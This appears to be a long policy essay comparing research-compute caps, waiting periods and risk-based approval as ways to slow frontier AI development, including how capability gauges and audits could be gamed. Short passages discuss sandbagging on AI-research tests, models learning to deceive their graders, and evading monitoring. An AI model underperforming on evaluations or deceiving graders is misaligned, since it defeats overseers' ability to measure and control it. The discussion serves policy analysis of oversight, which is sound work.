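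A cap on research compute would help the run limit last longer. If it halved the speed of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain would fall from g to the square root of g. A tenfold yearly gain would become about 3.2-fold, and after three years the run limit would have to fall to about 3e22 FLOP rather than 1e21.

Some critics of compute limits expect the opposite effect. They argue that companies neglect efficient methods because buying chips is easier, and that a limit would make them look harder for such methods. A sceptic can reply that a method that doubles efficiency is already worth billions of dollars to a company with a large computing bill, so the company has little reason to ignore it. But researchers who expect to double their compute may look for different methods from researchers who know they will never get more. Nobody has tested this at a frontier company.

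A fixed compute cap can quickly stop restricting frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each used less than 1e26 FLOP, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These included models that advanced the frontier. A run limit at SB 53's threshold of 1e26 FLOP would not have restricted most of the Claude models released that year.

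### How new chips erode a share cap

A share cap cuts research compute once, and growth then restores it. If a company's total compute grows by a factor of G each year, it regains its old research compute after

ln(cut) / ln(G) years

where "cut" is the factor by which the cap first reduced research compute.

The current growth rate is uncertain because companies don't publish yearly totals of their compute. Josh You estimates that spending, the nearest substitute, is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute as a year earlier, their compute may be growing four- to fivefold a year. This is a rough upper estimate, since some of the money pays for older chips under existing contracts.

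To keep research compute constant, the regulator has to divide the permitted share by G each year. The table starts from a 15% cap on a company that previously used 66% of its compute for research, which is a 4.4-fold cut.

| Yearly growth in total compute | Time until growth undoes the cut | Share that holds research compute constant after one year | After two years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 26 months | 7.5% | 3.8% |
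| 3-fold | 16 months | 5% | 1.7% |
| 4-fold | 13 months | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 5-fold | 11 months | 3% | 0.6% |

These percentages soon become too small to audit. Audits could be wrong by six percentage points, on the larger reading of Dean and Larsen's estimate. At fourfold growth, the required cap would shrink to that size within eight months.

If the cap were a fixed amount of research compute instead of a percentage, the regulator would not have to recalculate it, but auditors would still have to find a constant amount of research within a rapidly growing amount of other work. Slower growth in total compute would help more than a more elaborate formula.

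### Schedules, regulators and triggers

A legislature can write the yearly reductions into the law, let a regulator decide them, or tie them to a measurement.

A fixed schedule is predictable, so companies know how many chips to order, and lobbyists can change it only by persuading a legislature. But the legislature has to forecast progress years ahead. If it assumes threefold yearly gains and the true figure is tenfold, then after three years the largest lawful run has about 37 times the intended effective compute.

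Trends can change suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The models' error in predicting text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A schedule written in January 2026 from the previous three years' trend would have been out of date almost immediately. Some of the change may have come from larger training runs, which a run limit would have prevented.

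A regulator with discretion can respond to such surprises, as SB 27 would allow through quarterly reviews. But companies could also press for a looser cap every quarter, and a regulator that waits for convincing evidence may act after the dangerous model exists. The regulator also needs information from inside the companies. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had built three unreleased models since August, and the newest was well ahead of its best public one, so a regulator watching only public models would have been months behind.

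An automatic trigger is a rule written in advance. For example, the research share might fall from 15% to 10% once any company's best internal model passes a certain score. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, most of the delay from a constant share comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. A share that falls as capability rises would move some of the delay to that later period.

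A trigger should probably depend on a score rather than on how fast scores are rising. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic measured the acceleration that came with its Mythos Preview model. The growth rate rose 1.86-fold when the break in the trend was placed at one earlier model, and 4.28-fold when it was placed at the next model. A law that tightened the cap when the rate of progress doubled would have applied only under the second calculation.

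A government could also combine the three methods, with a schedule that sets the default, a trigger that can tighten the cap early, and a regulator that must approve any loosening. This may sometimes tighten the cap unnecessarily, but a government can usually reverse that more easily than the development of a dangerous model. The combination would still need a gauge that companies can't easily manipulate.

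### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting compute shares using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Any single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The index avoids this problem by comparing tests as well as models.

It uses item response theory, a statistical method common in school examinations. In a standard version, a model with ability C takes a test of difficulty D, and its expected score is

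P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Researchers then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method works even if different models have taken different tests. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the shared test links their scores.

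The index has detected large changes in the pace of AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also accelerated, but six months later, in October 2024, and by 40%, about half as much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason before they answer.

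Individual scores are imprecise too. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a likely range from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, that range spans about five months of progress. If the trigger were 155, a company with a score just below it could argue that it had not reached the trigger, while a regulator could argue that it already had. The law would have to specify whether the central estimate or the top of the range counts.

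The points also have no natural meaning. As with IQ, the statistical model determines the size of a point, so going from 120 to 130 need not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 160. The overall score is also an average, so a model could be much better at a dangerous subject such as biology than its score suggests. The AI Futures Project would therefore consider an index that concentrates on risky abilities, particularly automated AI research. Those abilities may be among the hardest to test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

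A company might also train a model to fail tests of AI research so that its cap stays loose, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on such tasks to bring out hidden skill, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also recommends keeping some tests private so that companies can't prepare for them.

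### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a gauge that doesn't use tests of this kind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. The usual measure is the loss:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other.

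OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Between those two losses, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

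He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. A second limit would follow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage. The proposal would limit capability, but a government could use the same measurements to trigger changes in a compute cap.

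Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because it already reflects better algorithms. If a new training method lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a limit at 0.70 still applies, while a limit on compute per run would have to fall tenfold to be as strict. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to compute for this reason. Loss also changes smoothly and, unlike a benchmark, doesn't run out of hard questions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

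Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, lists them along with Anthropic's figures for several models.

**Loss misses reinforcement learning.** The table compares four OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
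|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 looks the strongest of the four by loss, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have restricted almost nothing in that time, even though AI advanced enormously.

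Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (likely range 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open models overall. If the same were true at the leading companies, holding loss constant could at most about halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that closed models may behave differently, particularly once a limit gives companies a reason to improve everything except pretraining.

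**Developers can alter the measured loss without making the model less capable** by changing the training mix or the test format. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however intelligent it is. A company could hide subtler weaknesses of this kind and correct them after the measurement.

Companies' losses can also differ for innocent reasons. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.62. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not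 the levels. A common limit would require an outsider to test every company's models on the same text, which no company had trained on.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether OpenAI's sudden acceleration is real, because recent models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tests them on code. Ivanov's main result was similar for code, web pages and other text, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

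**A limit could encourage riskier training.** If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more compute into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high-scoring answers can learn to deceive its grader. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights Anthropic's warning that companies could find better ways to train while they wait, then use them all once the limit moved.

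This last drawback also applies to a run limit that counts only pretraining, but less to a cap on all research compute, which covers reinforcement learning. A regulator could therefore keep the cap on compute and use loss only to decide when to tighten it. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of them, though the regulator would need a rule for when the measures conflict.

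### Where tightening stops working

A regulator can enforce a run limit, however low, only on clusters that inspectors can find. *The Closing Window* describes such a limit eroding in two stages. At first, developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute than the limit allows, and the government can respond by lowering it. Later, small, unmonitored clusters become powerful enough to train these models, and lowering the limit no longer helps.

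MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the speed the draft assumes, such a cluster can perform about 5e23 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model would take 5e26 FLOP to train with current methods, algorithms would have to become 1,000 times as efficient before the cluster could train it in a year, or 16,000 times before a single H100 could.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 16 H100s are enough | Until one H100 is enough |
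|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 4.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |

These times are probably too short if the most important improvements help mainly large runs. They are too long if a dangerous model needs less than 5e26 FLOP today, and nobody knows how much it needs. Halving the cluster threshold to eight chips would gain less than eight months, even at the slowest rate in the table, and inspectors would have to find far more sites.

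Developers could get there sooner by connecting several permitted clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training produces, or having intelligence agencies search for such projects. Each measure is more intrusive than counting chips in large data centres, and capable opponents might disguise the traffic.

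A dangerous model that already exists is a harder problem. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. The largest downloadable models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A cap on training would not stop anyone who had a copy from running it, so governments would have to monitor inference, including on small clusters. If the model could do AI research, it could also help its owners find still more efficient methods.

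Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. By contrast, a government can restore weakened hardware monitoring. Barnett also doubts that anyone could recognise the point of no return when it came, and recommends acting early. The advice fits MIRI's support for a ban on research, but the calculation doesn't depend on that ban. Any run limit will eventually stop working if algorithms keep improving, and slowing their improvement makes the limit last longer.

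### Whether progress leaps ahead when a cap is lifted

A common objection to caps is that they only store up progress. Companies keep buying chips and having ideas, and when the cap ends they use them all at once. At one extreme, a company that spent two years under a cap would need only weeks to reach where it would have been without the cap. At the other extreme, it would resume at its old speed and stay two years behind.

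The result would most likely fall between the two. A company with enough chips could quickly start a much larger run, and it would have two years of untested ideas to try. But engineers learn from each increase in size, and a run a hundred times as large as any they have managed is more likely to fail. The company would also lack the revenue and research help that models built in the meantime would have provided. If investors had expected the cap to last, the company would own fewer chips too. No earlier technology is closely comparable, so any estimate of the leap's size rests mostly on judgement.

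The tighter a cap has become, the more dangerous it is to end it suddenly, because research compute jumps by more. Under a constant 15% cap, a company that returns to 66% increases its research compute 4.4-fold overnight, which makes research about twice as fast at a compute exponent of 0.45. If the regulator had instead lowered the share to 0.9% over two years to offset fourfold yearly growth, the same return to 66% would increase research compute 70-fold. Research would become almost 7 times as fast, or 28 times as fast at the exponent of 0.78 for fully automated research.

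The AI Futures Project calls this stored capacity "dry tinder". It worries more about it under an international agreement, which could last longer and leave more compute unused for research. For that case it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that if the agreement collapsed, neither side could race with the chips it had accumulated. It considers this less important for a domestic cap, because it expects such a cap to gain only a year or so.

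A leap does not necessarily cancel the benefit of the delay. Safety researchers would still have had two more years, and governments would have had time to prepare. But they would pass through the most dangerous range of capabilities faster than without a cap, just when they most needed time to study each new model. A government could reduce this danger by loosening the cap in steps. If it doubled the permitted share every six months, returning from 0.9% to 66% would take about three years, and it could stop if a new model behaved badly. This works only if the government ends the cap by choice, because a court ruling, an election or the collapse of a treaty would not leave time for steps.

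### Conditions for ending a limit

Proposals for a cap usually cover how it starts in much more detail than how it ends. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests several possible conditions for ending one: a field of alignment research with years of success, expert consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. It leaves the details open.

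Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end a compute cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined this question for an agreement between NATO members and China to limit training compute. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none specified what would count as success and end the treaty. Most only described how a country could leave.

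Finke judged possible conditions by four standards. Accuracy means the condition reflects the real risk, even when companies try to satisfy it without reducing the danger. Verifiability means everyone can tell when it has been met. A good condition should also leave countries enough control over their own affairs and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives most weight to accuracy, followed by national control, verifiability and precedent.

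| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
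| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for a cap is easy to verify but has nothing to do with safety. Developers who expect the cap to expire can also prepare for it, which would add to the jump in capabilities when it ends. A period without accidents is weak evidence that ending the cap is safe, because the weaker models allowed under it may be safe while stronger ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident deliberately.

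Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy, but experts would have to agree on what counts. They might require mathematical proof that a system can't cause certain harms, though many developers consider such proof unattainable, or they might require a system to withstand attempts to make it produce dangerous output. In one test that Finke cites, no attacker succeeded in all ten test cases during 3,000 hours of work, but several people succeeded in all ten within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. The experts would therefore have to decide in advance how much testing is enough.

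Finke proposes starting the limit before settling how it ends. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member states would then have to agree to these conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This resembles the ozone treaties, in which countries first committed to research and agreed on specific measures later, except that the limit on AI would apply from the start.

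A country could also withdraw with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to respond. Finke would leave out this clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, since withdrawals from arms treaties, such as North Korea's from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, have caused serious disputes.

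If efficiency triples every year, a training run at an unchanged limit would have 243 times as much effective compute after five years. With tenfold yearly gains, it would have 100,000 times as much. The new organisation would therefore need the power to tighten the limit long before it had settled the conditions for loosening it. Disagreement also favours whoever wants the limit to end, because members must consent to extend it. If the agreement instead continued until members accepted new conditions, a country that wanted to resume development would have a stronger reason to negotiate them, though it might also be less willing to sign the agreement in the first place.

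## Comparing a cap with other ways to slow development

A compute cap limits how much research a company can do, whichever models its researchers use. Governments have two main alternatives. They could impose a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. Or they could require approval for each new model, granted only if auditors accept the developer's case that the model is safe.

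When choosing between these methods, it helps to compare what each requires someone to verify, how soon it slows progress, whether it still works once AI does the research, and how much it leaves to officials' judgement.

### How a waiting period works

AI research speeds up when a company uses its newest model to help develop the next one. A waiting period delays that use. The company can continue its research, but only with older models. A related rule, the freeze, bans research with any model above a chosen level of capability, however old the model is.

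In SB 27, the period starts when the company last changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Lifland and colleagues, the company may not use the model to automate research, or use what the model writes to materially improve its own training methods, until the period ends.

Amodei proposed a national waiting period in his second essay on pacing, on November 30, 2026. He described the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs that AI companies have given their models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human taking part or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that no company should do it. He wants the law to draw a line somewhere between the two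 ends, and suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could lengthen.

Anthropic will experiment with a shorter wait of 14 days for each model that "advances the frontier", Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), describes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

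Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The extra time let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A waiting period needs a rule for which models count as new. Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small upgrades add up until they trigger a new wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the weights, which identifies the exact version, and could use that version only for safety testing for the next 10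 days. Lawmakers could extend the wait to 90 days as models develop faults that take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one named version, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

Training could continue during the wait. If the law also stopped the next round of training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused improvements would build up.

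### How much time a waiting period gains

To compare a waiting period with a cap, suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model takes the same amount of work as the last and doubles the speed of research. The table shows the day each model would be ready. It assumes the cap halves the speed of research, which is roughly what a 15% cap does at a compute exponent of 0.45.

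| Model | No limit | 60-day wait | Cap | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 120 | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Second | 180 | 210 | 360 | 390 |
| Third | 210 | 270 | 420 | 480 |
| Fourth | 225 | 300 | 450 | 540 |
| Fifth | 233 | 330 | 465 | 570 |
| Sixth | 236 | 345 | 473 | 600 |

The waiting period doesn't delay the first model, because the company is still using its old model to build it. By the sixth model the delay has grown to 109 days, nearly twice the length of the wait, because the company loses time with each generation. The cap delays the first model by 120 days, but once progress is very fast, it slows the company less than the waiting period does. The company needs about a week to get from the fifth model to the sixth under the cap, 15 days with the waiting period, and 30 days with both.

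This difference in timing is the AI Futures Project's main reason for combining the two. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post from the group, rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and says supporters should push for one over the other if it proves much more feasible.

In the group's forecasting model, which is far more detailed than this example, a waiting period also delays later milestones more than earlier ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians of very wide ranges.

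Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, but they conclude that his proposals would not. They used the same forecasting model as the group, so their result does not independently support the group's estimates.

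Both sets of estimates may be too high for the rules Amodei and Anthropic describe. Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, while Amodei's version covers only significant ones. Even these estimated delays are well short of the year the group expects from a 15% cap. A waiting period would have to be much longer to delay development by as much. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months, or a ban on doing AI research with any model made after January 2026.

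Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gains even less time. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so when training starts in January the company can use whatever its researchers learned. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The security repairs may prove more valuable than the delay.

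### Whether a waiting period avoids counting compute

A waiting period looks easier to verify than a cap because nobody has to calculate what percentage of a company's compute goes to research. A company could manipulate that calculation, and Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 lets each developer decide how to measure its operations.

But auditors would still need to know about all of the company's chips because, as Lifland argues, the company could run the new model on chips that nobody monitors. Approval systems have the same weakness, since a company could train an unapproved model somewhere else.

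Hidden chips may do more damage under a waiting period than under a share cap. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s hides 1,000 of them. Under a 15% cap, using them all for research would raise its true research share to about 16%. Under a waiting period, the company could use them to run the forbidden model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2e11 operations to write a token, so 1,000 H100s running at a tenth of their rated speed could write about 500,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 10,000 research agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The company's human researchers could then lawfully test the agents' ideas on the other 99,000 chips.

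As under a cap, auditors would also have to separate safety work from capability research, because SB 27 lets a company use a new model for safety work during the waiting period. Lifland and colleagues find the bill's definition of that period good but somewhat vague, and think it may need more detail to be enforceable. annawang's design allows only safety testing, which would leave fewer disputed cases. Auditors could also check the models running on the company's chips against the hashes it has filed.

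The company could also let a friendly startup do some of its research, as it could under a cap. Extending the waiting period to outside users would prevent this, but the company would then have to monitor what its customers do with the model or withhold it from all of them.

Waiting periods therefore only partly avoid the need to count compute. Auditors wouldn't need conversion rates between chips or the exact share of compute used for research, but they would need a more complete list of the company's chips than a share cap requires.

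### Approval based on risk

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Under an approval system, auditors examine the case, and if it doesn't convince them, the developer has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

Amodei has argued for official approval of AI models since at least June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) explains that he compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass outside tests before anyone may fly them. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed on any of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

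His November proposal would apply earlier in a model's development. Companies would assess the risks, including weaknesses in their own security, each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step, as well as a commercial release. Independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that the safeguards worked as the company described.

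The argument for this approach is that a model's danger depends on how a company builds and guards it as well as on how capable it is. Amodei lists careful training, good tests, the ability to look inside a model, and a willingness to hold it back. He believes that "with the right choices" companies can make the risks very small. A cap would treat two models trained with equal compute alike, even if they differed greatly in these respects. Approval also gives a company a reason to make its model safer, because it can then proceed sooner, whereas a cap would give it no extra compute for doing so.

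Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also favours controls tied to risk, and has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. In the running LessWrong thread *evhub's Shortform* (evhub, 2022), Hubinger argued for blocking the internal use of new models rather than moving compute away from research, mostly as part of a system in which blocking would depend on risk assessments.

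Unlike a cap, blocking internal use limits the harm a misaligned model could do inside an AI company. A model used there may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its successor, even if the company keeps its research compute within the 15% cap.

The AI Futures Project doesn't object strongly to blocking internal use, since elifland and romeo rate a waiting period, which blocks internal use for a fixed time, almost as highly as a cap. However, their comparison doesn't cover risk assessment. The larger disagreement is over whether to slow down now, regardless of what risk assessments find, or only when one finds a problem.

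### Westover's objections

Westover, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that approval based on safety cases would come too late and stop too little. Even if auditors could perfectly identify which models were dangerous to use, a company could continue at full speed until it had almost built one. It might then be unable to stop as quickly as it had planned. By then, a foreign government could also steal the methods for building such a model from the company's computers.

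Waiting would also make international agreement harder. A company or country that slows down now shows that it is serious, while a promise to stop later is hard to believe. If the pause came suddenly, governments might not have enough time to negotiate.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgements while facing heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that dangerous models would still pass, and would then have official approval. The lack of clear standards could also let regulators favour some companies over others.

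Companies might respond by hiding problems. If a bad result can stop a model, a developer has less reason to release models or to give them tasks where they might misbehave, such as tests of hacking ability. The public would then know less about what the best models can do.

Some of these objections apply less to Amodei's version, which covers training and internal use as well as releases and would include security in its risk assessments. Evaluators inside the company could also see test results that the company would prefer not to publish. These features don't answer the objection that the science is too weak, and companies could still improve their algorithms at full speed before asking for approval.

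A supporter of approval could answer the objection about weak science by putting the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, the auditors should refuse every such model, and the system becomes a pause. Westover lists a smaller objection, that pausing for too long might let an adversary build powerful AI first. The system could therefore be far too lax or far too strict, depending on how the auditors treat uncertainty and how well they resist pressure.

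Lifland wants governments to have the power to block a model. He thinks these decisions will unavoidably involve disputed judgements, but the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Westover also wants governments to use risk assessments in deciding how fast AI should advance, and objects only to relying on them alone.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that careful companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Approval would mostly stop careless developers if Amodei is right, but if the AI Futures Project is right, no honest safety case for a very powerful model could succeed for years.

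### The three methods compared

| | Research-share cap | Waiting period | Approval based on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to verify | All chips, and the share of work that is research | All chips, and which model each research job uses | All chips, and whether the model is safe |
| How soon it slows progress | Immediately | Slightly at first, more as AI takes over research | When a model first fails |
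| Effect once research is automated | Stronger, if the cap counts AI agents | Strongest at this stage | Depends on whether auditors can keep up |
| Judgement left to officials | Some, mainly about what counts as research | Some, mainly about which models and uses count | A great deal |

Auditors' ability to keep up depends on whether the law lets a company proceed before they finish testing its model. If new models arrived every two weeks and a proper assessment took two months, a rule that let the company proceed before then would be useless. If the company had to wait, approval would include a delay of at least two months. A fixed wait guarantees auditors a minimum amount of time, so automated research makes it more attractive even to people who prefer approval.

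A cap doesn't give auditors that time with each model, and it can't stop a particular model that turns out to be dangerous. But it slows the company from the first day, before anyone has agreed on how to measure risk. Governments could use all three methods together. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed, so a state cap like the one in SB 27 could exist alongside federal approval.

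### The politics of slowing down

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects governments to try to slow AI in the near future, whether or not anyone has worked out a good method. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he distinguishes three approaches: limits on resources such as compute, safety standards a company must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. He thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence.

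Limits on compute have an early political advantage because they are "easy to measure and easy to agree to". They even appeal to some people who want AI to spread quickly. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to serving users, and Leicht sees a similar idea in David Sacks's doubts about self-improving AI. A company that already wants to sell more of its compute gives up little by accepting a cap. But Leicht warns that companies could easily game such limits.

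Leicht also distinguishes slowing AI development from safety regulation. A government could slow AI without telling companies how to build it, which would give society time to adapt and might prevent a harsher crackdown later. People who distrust regulators therefore have a reason to prefer a cap or a waiting period to an approval requirement. If nobody prepares a workable method, Leicht expects frightened politicians to choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or banning the release of new models.

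Other critics reject the call to slow down. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), the blogger Rod Trent writes that Amodei's word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning that it protects Anthropic from competitors. This suspicion applies most to approval, because a large company with many safety researchers can produce a convincing safety case more easily than a startup. SB 27's cap, by contrast, would restrict only the biggest spenders and leave smaller rivals free to catch up. Slowing down may be wise whatever Anthropic's motives are, but those motives are a good reason not to let the company write the rules.

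The columnist Marc Thiessen warns that a freeze would give China the advantage. His objection applies to all three methods, since each would slow American companies and none would directly bind Chinese ones. Amodei replies that the United States has a large enough lead to allow reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls. This reply supports a modest slowdown better than a long one, because the lead is limited.

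Gan's model also supports an economic argument against slowing research. In the model, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe almost as much as the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research. The two results differ by at most one percentage point. If safety researchers mainly need more time, slowing capability research would be worth more than the model suggests.
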